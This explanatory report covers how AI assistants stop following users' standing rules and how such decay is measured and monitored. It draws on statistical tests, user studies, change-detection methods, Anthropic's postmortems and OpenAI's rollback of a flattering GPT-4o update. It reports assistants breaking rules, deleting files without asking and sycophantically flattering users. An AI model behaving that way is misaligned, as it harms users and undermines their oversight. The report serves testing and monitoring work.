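McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two versions differ, and estimates how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. If the update made no difference to how often the assistant follows the rule, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 9 or 10 heads in 10 tosses is 11/1,024. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives 22/1,024, or *p* = 0.02. For all 26 flips together, *p* is 0.85, so the overall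 result is no evidence of a problem.

The p-value of 0.02 would be fairly strong evidence if the tester had planned to test only that rule. But if the 200 cases cover five rules, the tester has five chances of getting a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.05 for each rule, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 23%, and with twenty rules it can reach 64%.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of rules. With five rules, the threshold becomes 0.01, and the result for the rule against lists no longer meets it. Nine new failures with no new passes would have met it (*p* = 0.004). This correction can miss real changes when there are many rules. Xu and Wu instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes it reports.

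After a result like 9 to 1, the best next step is to collect new conversations for that one rule and repeat the comparison. The ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies this time because the tester chose the rule in advance. When a rule guards against serious harm, the user shouldn't have to wait for a statistically significant result before acting. For example, if the new model deletes files without asking in even one case where the old model asked, the user has reason to block unapproved deletions before switching.

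Once a tester confirms that a rule works less well, the usual remedy is to reword it for the new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account of how the company Tursio moved its product to newer models, describes a cycle of testing, rewriting the prompts that fail, and retesting until all pass. A separate set of regression tests then checks that the rest of the product still works. The paper reports that this process shortened a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

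Someone who keeps rewording a rule until it passes the same 40 cases may also end up with wording that works only for those cases. Setting aside a quarter of the conversations at the start, and testing only the final version on them, gives a fairer estimate of how well the new wording will work.

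## Whether users notice when a rule stops being followed

Few people run the comparisons described above, so most learn that a rule has stopped working only by spotting a breach. There is little direct evidence of how often they do. No known study has followed people with their own standing rules through a long chat and recorded whether they noticed the first breach. In the closest experiment, people saw a list of requirements next to short replies and noticed a little under half the breaches. The rest of the evidence comes from chat logs, complaints and experiments on other kinds of change.

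Noticing is also only the first step. A user who sees a breach may blame the wrong cause, or may say nothing about it.

### Seeing the breach

In the most closely related experiment, *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each task had three firm requirements, for example installation within one week, which stayed on screen beside the assistant's reply. Every participant judged three replies, two of which broke one requirement each. Participants marked any paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant about them. At the end, the researchers explained each broken requirement and asked whether the participant had noticed it.

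For half the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each column covers 180 replies that broke a requirement.

| | No questions first | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the breach | 50% | 40% |
| Described the breach in their request | 38% | 30% |
| Left the offending paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% |
| Accepted the whole reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

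Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Across both groups, participants said they had noticed the breach in 162 of the 360 replies (45%). They described it to the assistant in about 117 of those cases and left the paragraph that broke the rule unchanged in about 39. In another 84 cases, they suspected a problem but didn't identify it. They kept the paragraph in 90% of those cases, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%).

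In some ways, real users are probably less likely to notice a breach than the study's participants were. The researchers told participants to compare each reply with the requirements, whereas a user's own rule may be fifty turns back in the chat. The researchers also explained a breach before asking whether participants had noticed it, which may have led some to say they had. But the requirements weren't the participants' own and they had nothing at stake, so a user who bans bullet points because they hate them might look harder.

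Users also get more than one chance to notice a broken rule in a long chat. If a user has a 45% chance of noticing each breach, independently of the others, the chance of missing three in a row is about 17%. That is good enough for a rule about lists, but the first breach of a rule about deleting files may already cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

The clarifying questions made people check less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, against 81 in the other group, and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They were also worse at catching breaches in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They described 23% of those breaches and 37% of the others. For example, a reply might respect a user's wish to install the lock personally but choose one that arrives too late. An assistant that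 answers "Got it, no lists from now on" might make users less watchful too, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Why some breaches are hard to see

Users can see when an assistant breaks a rule against lists, because the list appears on the screen. But an assistant that deletes files without asking may report only that the folder is now tidy, so the user has to remember that it should have asked first.

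*Repair as Representational Work* collects 18 public accounts by people who built software with AI, including examples of breaches that users noticed and breaches they missed. One author understood very little of the code but could tell that the assistant had dropped a rule about currency, because fractional amounts appeared in the running program. Another author didn't notice when the assistant added an unrequested login library to the project's settings. Such accounts can't show how often users miss a breach, since people can only write about the breaches they eventually found.

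A reply can also break a rule while appearing to follow it. In an example from Zhu and Yuan, the user asked for every reply to be a numbered list of exactly three items. Six turns later, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a paragraph with the words "first", "second" and "third", then added another point. Someone skimming the reply could easily take it for the requested list. GPT-5.4 made a more obvious mistake when it recommended $349 headphones eight turns after the user had ruled out anything above $50, but only a user who remembers the limit would notice.

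A reply can also look compliant because the model still follows some of the rules. In Gamage's experiment, the incident reports kept their reference numbers even as bullet points began to appear. If a user becomes suspicious and asks about a rule the model has stopped following, the model may still recite it correctly.

Gradual change is easy to underestimate. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed their opinions with a chatbot over several turns, and the gap between the two positions narrowed. Participants noticed this but thought the gap had narrowed much less than the researchers measured. A fall in compliance from 95% to 80% may be even harder to notice, because most replies still follow the rule.

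### Changes that people notice at once

In August 2026 ChatGPT began to swear. A TechRadar writer first noticed it in a casual chat about a television series, heard the same from colleagues, and quickly found two Reddit threads about it (*ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*). A single swear word was enough to reveal the change, because it was visible and didn't fit the writer's years of experience with how ChatGPT talks.

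Users noticed just as quickly when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter them. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), the update came out late one week and drew widespread complaints and mockery, and OpenAI had withdrawn it for free users by the following Tuesday. Fortune quotes Sam Altman calling the new personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

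Both changes affected many people at once, so they could compare their experiences. If ChatGPT stops following one person's rule about file names, that person can't check with other users because the rule was theirs alone.

### Working out the cause

The TechRadar writer looked for an explanation in OpenAI's Model Spec, which had changed that week, and cited its guideline against swearing. But that guideline was already in the October 2025 version, so it can't explain why the swearing began in August 2026. The writer said they didn't know whether OpenAI had intended the change.

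People may not even be able to tell whether a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people use face recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with an old or a new model picked at random. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed both counts during the comparison.

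In a face recognition study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants judged correctly whether the model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons. They said it was different in 57% of the cases where it had changed and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at recognising that nothing had changed. A simpler reading is that participants couldn't tell and tended to answer "different" either way. Nearly every search used a new portrait, which could hide a change of model or look like one. Chat users have a similar difficulty because they rarely send the same request twice, although face recognition is otherwise very different from chat.

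Software also has trouble recognising a new model that takes over in the middle of a chat. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested classifiers trained to recognise models by their writing. When one Claude model, Haiku, was passed off as another, Sonnet, the classifiers detected 87% of its replies if it had written the whole dialogue, but only 54% if it had taken over from Sonnet. Readers may therefore find it hard to tell from the writing that a product has switched models mid-chat.

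Users' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. It used only models that had stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. These votes concern the general quality of replies, but they show that a rise in complaints isn't proof of a worse model. This is less of a problem for rules with a definite test, since a 160-word reply exceeds a 150-word limit however demanding the reader has become.

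Failing to notice an update can do harm even when the new model is better. Bansal and colleagues reported this in 2019 in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's advice on elderly patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 patients are elderly. The old AI is correct for all 60 of them and for 20 of the 40 younger patients, so it is 80% accurate. The doctor follows its advice for the elderly patients and decides alone for the younger ones, getting 36 of those 40 right, so together they get 96 right. The new AI is correct for 54 elderly and 36 younger patients, so it is 90% accurate. If the doctor still follows it only for elderly patients, the number they get right together falls from 96 to 90.

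A user who has learned that an assistant always asks before deleting files but often exceeds the word limit may count words and stop watching the files. If an update makes the assistant keep to the word limit but delete files without asking, it could follow more of the rules overall and still cause more damage. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve a system's overall performance but make it worse for particular users.

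### Reporting the breach

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. The model labeled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

That percentage measures how often users said nothing, and a user who said nothing may have noticed the failure and left. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to object. In conversations with several turns, users did not overtly react to 50% of the failures. The failures also include wrong facts and misunderstood goals, so neither figure is specific to broken standing rules.

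Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern still held by having four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But the original users never saw the new replies, so this result is weak evidence of what people notice now.

Some users speak up about failures more than others. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% among the least skilled. The comparison is partly circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged users' skill from the same conversations and treated passive acceptance of replies as a sign of low skill.

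When users object, they may not mention the rule. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave assistants vague instructions such as "Improve the flow", and one said they rarely gave feedback at all. Companies also can't easily find unreported cases by searching for keywords. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems, uses dropped instructions and format violations in WildChat as difficult targets because no particular wording marks them.

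### What forum complaints can establish

In the OpenAI forum thread *GPTs are no longer following instructions*, a user wrote that custom GPTs that had worked for months had not been following their instructions "since yesterday". The problem affected all of the user's GPTs at once, so a badly worded instruction is an unlikely cause. The thread is good evidence that the user noticed a change and of when they noticed it.

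The thread is poor evidence of how large the change was. The user estimated that compliance had dropped from 100% to 10%, but didn't mention counting. It also doesn't establish a cause. One reply suggested that too many people were using the service, and another blamed a hidden "user-trust vector", without evidence. The problem went away after the user mentioned it on Discord, but the user didn't know whether OpenAI had fixed something.

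In *Bug Custom GPTs don't load their instructions*, a user's custom GPTs behaved like the default assistant on the web for several weeks but worked normally in the mobile app. The user had also tried other browsers, a private window and other networks. The most likely explanation is that the web version never sent the instructions to the model. That would be a product fault rather than decay, and rewording the rule wouldn't help. By contrast, the user in *Custom instructions aren't working anymore* found that the model could still state its instructions, so they had probably reached the model.

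Collecting many complaints gives a better idea of timing. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using, and found that some versions drew stronger criticism than others. Reviewers often compared the app with earlier versions, and recurring complaints included perceived declines in memory. Negative reviews leave out users who noticed nothing or didn't write one, so they can't show how often rules fail.

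Complaints can also mix up different problems. In the Reddit posts paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), one user says ChatGPT no longer keeps track of context, and another says it ignores their choice of model. Both users feel ignored, but the second may be describing automatic switching between models.

### What an interface could show

The simplest aid would be a panel listing the current rules. Users could see when a rule had disappeared or been reworded, but they would still have to compare each reply with the list. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had such a list next to every reply and missed more than half the breaches.

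If a tool marked replies that broke a rule, users would not have to compare each reply with their rules themselves. In July 2026, *Repair as Representational Work* examined the documentation of ten rule and memory features in coding tools, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. None of the ten was documented to tell users when a reply broke a stored rule, though the paper did not test the tools themselves.

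The paper proposes keeping a list of rules. Once the user confirms a result that obeys a rule, that rule is added to the list along with a way to check it. If the assistant later breaks the rule, the user gets a notice describing something they can see, such as a missing approval window, instead of one pointing to the code. This is still only a design.

The best evidence that a live display can help comes from *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 246 people to chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no display, a fixed chart of six traits such as empathy and flattery, or a chart that updated after every message and reported the largest shift. Both charts showed scores computed from the model's internal activity. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly the chatbot had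 shown each trait. Both charts brought these ratings closer to the scores, and the updating chart had the larger effect.

The effects were modest, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The researchers also judged accuracy against the same internal scores that the charts displayed, so part of the improvement may come from remembering the chart. A trait such as empathy is also quite different from a rule the user has set.

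Software could also warn the model instead of the user. *Models Recall What They Violate* tested a monitor that checked each turn and sent the model a message naming any broken constraint. After naming a constraint in one warning, the monitor named it again in the next warning 65% of the time. Every conversation in the test had the monitor, so the figure can't show how much the warnings helped. But it suggests that many breaches continue after a warning, and users would need to know about those.

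A program that keeps its own list of rules could also compare the list with each new summary and notify the user if a rule is missing. To prevent a case like the OpenClaw inbox incident, it would then have to pause the agent until the user replied. None of these experiments tested whether people would act on such a notice.

Users would soon learn to ignore any of these warnings if most were false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies break a rule, and the program uses the judge that Canaverde and colleagues validated. At the error rates they measured, the program would correctly mark about 49 of the 50 but also about 111 replies that obeyed the rule, so more than two-thirds of the marks would be wrong. Marks are therefore most promising for rules that code can check reliably, such as a word limit or a ban on lists.

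## Monitoring rules in daily use and detecting unannounced changes

Marking every doubtful reply produces many false alarms, but a developer who only wants to know how often an assistant breaks a rule can work from a modest sample. Each week, the developer can check a sample of real replies against the rules in force to see whether the assistant still follows them. The developer can also send the same fixed questions on a schedule to find out whether the model has changed. Users' requests vary from week to week, so the fixed questions help show whether a change in the results comes from the model or from the requests.

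### Sampling real replies

The log should make it possible to find out later what the failures have in common. For each sampled reply, it needs:

- the rule and where the user keeps it
- whether the reply gave the assistant an occasion to break the rule, and the verdict
- the depth, counted from the turn in which the user last stated the rule
- whether compaction has occurred since then
- the model's name and version, the company serving it, and settings such as reasoning effort
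- the version of the application and its system prompt.

Most replies come early in a chat, so a simple random sample contains few late ones. Suppose 5% of replies come after turn 30, and the assistant breaks a rule in 20% of those but in only 1% of earlier replies. The overall breach rate is 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%), which looks low, and a random sample of 50 would include only two or three late replies. It is better to draw 25 replies from each group and report the two rates separately. Weighting each rate by its group's share of traffic, as above, gives the overall rate. Chats that have been through compaction should also form a separate group. Each chat should supply only one reply, since breaches within a chat tend to cluster.

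Averaging over rules can hide a failure in the same way. If an assistant breaks each of ten rules 2% of the time and one of them rises to 20%, the average breach rate rises only to 3.8%.

Each rule therefore needs its own alarm. In an invented example, the assistant normally breaks a rule in 2% of replies. The team checks 50 replies a week and investigates if four or more break the rule. A normal week brings one breach on average, and the chance of four or more is

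1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 3,

or about 1.8%. If the breach rate rises to 10%, the alarm sounds in about 75% of weeks, and the chance of missing the problem two weeks running is about 6%.

With ten such rules, the team gets at least one false alarm about one week in six, or roughly nine a year. A team that investigates nine non-existent problems may stop taking the alarm seriously. Raising the threshold to five breaches reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. Checking a second sample works better. When a rule sets off the alarm, the team draws 50 fresh replies for that rule alone and acts only if at least three break it.

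| Alarm | Weeks with a false alarm (ten rules) | Chance of catching a rise to 10% in a given week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four breaches in 50 | 16% | 75% |
| Five breaches in 50 | 3% | 57% |
| Four in 50, then three in a fresh 50 | 1.4% | 67% |

None of these alarms is good at detecting small changes. If the breach rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the four-breach alarm sounds in only about 14% of weeks, so the team should also keep a running total of breaches over several months.

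For the rule about confirming deletions, code should check every deletion in the log rather than a weekly sample, because deletions are rare and a single breach can do lasting harm.

### Sending the same questions on a schedule

The fixed questions can be the saved conversations that testers use to compare two known versions of a model. After an unannounced change, the old version may no longer be available, so the team has to run the conversations while everything is working and keep the replies to compare with later ones.

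Running the full set every day is expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that detect whether a model has changed at all, and a team can use one to decide when to run the full set.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of replies to the same prompts. One batch comes from a reference, such as the same service at an earlier date, and the other from the service as it is now. The test lines up pairs of replies and counts the positions at which their text matches. If nothing has changed, replies should match those in the other batch about as often as those in their own. The distance between the batches is

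*D* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the average numbers of matches within each batch and *B* is the average between them. With 12 matches within each batch and 9 between them, *D* is 6. To find out whether chance could produce that distance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the batches many times and recalculate *D*. If very few shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the service has probably changed.

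In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as watermarking or storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. It was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses where other software can access a company's models. All 31 were supposed to serve Meta's Llama models, but in summer 2024, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

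*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that offer access to well-known models and flagged one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. According to the study, a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Cheaper tests for hourly use

Token probabilities contain more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Some services also return the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes other users' requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several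 requests, before and after, and computes

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large *S* would be by chance.

The researchers compared three methods on five small models, each of which they had altered in 58 ways. The AUC in the table measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

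| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs, calculated at GPT-4.1's prices, matter to someone who watches hundreds of endpoints every hour, but a weekly check of one model would cost about $2 a year with the algebra questions and less than $1 with Model Equality Testing. For most teams, the better reason to track log probabilities is that the method could detect even a single step of additional training. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

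Hourly testing also needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% significance level a single endpoint would produce about 440 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. Over more than four months in 2025, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. They asked some of the providers about the earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a particular change.

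The researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the average rate would have meant about six, so the models that OpenAI serves to developers seem to have been unusually stable. This result doesn't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI can also change the system prompt or the choice of model. The researchers did flag a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, which is a good reason to log the provider as well as the model's name.

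For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They send these prompts at a temperature near zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, and near zero it almost always picks the likeliest. If a change to the model raises one tied token's score by *δ* relative to the other, the chance of getting that token at temperature *τ* becomes

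*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*δ*/*τ*)).

With *δ* = 0.01, this is 50.2% at a temperature of 1 but over 99.99% at 0.001, so at the lower temperature a tiny change in the model makes an even choice nearly certain.

The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, a tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, but all five prompts do so together only about once in a thousand checks. With hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same price. In a live trial with daily checks, the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

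The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of the endpoints they searched. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because testers then can't see the first token the model writes.

These tests detect any change in a model but don't measure rule-following, and a changed model may follow a user's rules as well as before. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between services was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on a programming test (R² = 0.39). An alarm is a reason to run the saved conversations, which will show whether the model now follows any rule less well.

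### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Claude's replies got worse for some users in August and early September 2025, although Anthropic had not meant to change how its models behaved. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

Starting on August 5, 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, which were meant for a much longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get a run of poor replies while another noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%.

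A second bug, introduced on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in some English replies, and some code contained syntax errors. A program that checked real replies against the rule "reply only in English" could easily have caught the stray characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

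The third bug was harder to find. To choose each token, the system first selects the most probable candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper fault in the fast, approximate method used to select candidates. In late August engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

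Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs. They weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the systems that served real users, where the misrouting happened. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered the bugs. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

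In the early weeks, the bug would have been hard to detect from an average benchmark score. It affected 0.8% of requests, so it could have lowered a score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted reply had been wrong. That is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test with a score of 80%. The scheduled probes described above would probably have missed it too, since ten independent requests would have had only an 8% chance of reaching a wrong server in early August. That chance would have risen to 83% in the worst hour.

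Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program directly. This is a reasonable criticism of the response to the third bug, because comparing the approximate selection with an exact one over many inputs would test for that fault without relying on its effects on whole replies.

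### Changes around the model in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar episode with a different kind of cause. The company had made three changes to the Claude Code product. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16 it added length limits to the system prompt, including a 100-word limit on final replies unless the task needed more. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

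None of these changes affected the API, so a test that sent fixed questions to Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, however sensitive it was. Probes need to use the same product and settings as users, and some should resume an old session instead of starting a new one.

As in 2025, the company's own use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Two unrelated experiments made the March bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. The length limits had passed weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one by one. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users' symptoms also varied widely with when they used the tool and which features they relied on, making a common cause harder to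 see.

Customers with their own logs were better able to detect unannounced changes. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and reported that performance had fallen below an earlier baseline.

In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that OpenAI's October 2025 investigation into complaints about its coding agent Codex found no single large fault. The Codex team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which compaction had encouraged. A log that records compaction would let a team check for its effects directly.

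### Privacy, changing judges and missing logs

Sampling real chats requires a person or a program to read them. A company can reduce the intrusion by checking the chats automatically where they are already stored, and keeping only the verdict, the type of rule, the depth and the version numbers. The wording of a rule can itself be private ("never mention my divorce"), so the log should record only the rule's type unless the user has agreed to more. But engineers still need some full conversations to find out why the assistant broke a rule and whether the verdict was correct. They can ask users for permission, though the people who agree may use the assistant differently from those who don't.

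Even a judge that never changes can cause false alarms by marking compliant replies as breaches. With a true breach rate of 2%, the judge that Canaverde and colleagues validated would mark about 13% of replies as breaches, and the four-breach alarm would sound in about 92% of normal weeks. Since that judge rarely missed a breach, a person could read only the replies it marked, about seven a week for each rule, and count the confirmed breaches.

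If the provider updates the judge, the judge's standards may shift and make an unchanged assistant appear to decay. The team should use a dated snapshot as the judge and have it score the same few hundred hand-labelled replies every week. If its verdicts on those replies change, the judge or its settings have changed. Before the provider retires the snapshot, the team should have the old and new judges score the same replies for a few weeks to measure the difference and reset its thresholds.

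Users of consumer products have no log beyond their chat history, but they can still test their own rules.

### What one user can do in ten minutes a month

The preparation takes longer than ten minutes, but only once. The user picks the one rule that matters most and writes five short requests that tempt the assistant to break it. For the rule against lists, these could ask for a packing list, a comparison of two phones, a recipe, a set of directions and a summary of an article. Then, once a month:

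1. Check that the rule is still in the settings, word for word.
2. Send each request in a new chat and count the replies that break the rule.
3. Send one of the requests in a long chat that is already under way, and record the result separately.
4. Write down the date, the results and the model name shown in the menu.

For a rule about deletions, the test should use a folder of worthless copies.

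Five requests can reliably reveal only a large drop in compliance. If compliance in new chats falls from 98% to 50%, at least one of the five replies will break the rule about 97% of the time. If it falls to 90%, the chance is only 41%. Even if compliance stays at 98%, about one monthly check in ten will include a breach. After a single breach, the user should therefore send the five requests again before rewriting the rule.

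If the rule keeps failing, the dated notes make a much more useful complaint than "it got worse". In its 2026 account, Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

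## How AI companies announce, document and reverse changes in model behaviour

A user whose monthly check turns up a failing rule would naturally check the release notes to see whether the company has changed something. OpenAI's notes for ChatGPT mention rule-following fairly often, but only as an improvement.

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had "enhanced instruction-following". In June 2025 it wrote that ChatGPT's search followed instructions better, "especially in longer conversations". It published similar notes about custom instructions in November 2025 (at the time of the em dash announcement), voice chats in January and February 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026. OpenAI did not give a compliance rate for the old or new version in any of these notes, or say which kinds of rule it tested.

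Updates can also make rule-following worse. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol passed fewer instruction checks than GPT-5.5, with exact formatting accounting for most of the difference. OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-5.6 listed new tool, caching and reasoning features but did not mention formatting. The company may not have known about the decline, but developers who relied on the changelog had no particular reason to retest their formatting rules.

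Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps are shorter. The April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, mentions software engineering, long coding tasks and vision, then links to a blog post. No entry from late October 2025 to mid-November 2026 mentions instruction-following.

One entry in OpenAI's changelog, dated September 25, 2026, comes close to the notice a user needs when a standing rule stops working. The company named two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, said it had fixed a bug that made them worse at understanding images, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations.

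### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. Willison (2025), who had found the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update to GPT-4o combined many small training changes that the company had tested separately. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, a score that makes highly rated replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

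Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it launched the model.

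OpenAI's April 25 release note listed better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users discovered the flattery by using ChatGPT. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user asked when they would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

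The reversal was fast:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout, which it finished on Friday.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not name the version it restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, identifies it as the snapshot of November 20, 2024. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it returned to the "previous" version, since the company had also updated GPT-4o in March 2025. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's behaviour before and after the rollback would need to know which version was restored.

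OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, recommended custom instructions to people who wanted different behaviour. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports whether an instruction such as "don't praise me" worked while the faulty update was live. The April tests would have been poorly suited to finding broken standing rules, because average ratings from many users can stay high while one person's rule fails.

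### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to list known limitations with incremental updates.

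Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches, because a blocked launch has no release note. Its promises about communication are easier to check, and it has only partly kept them.

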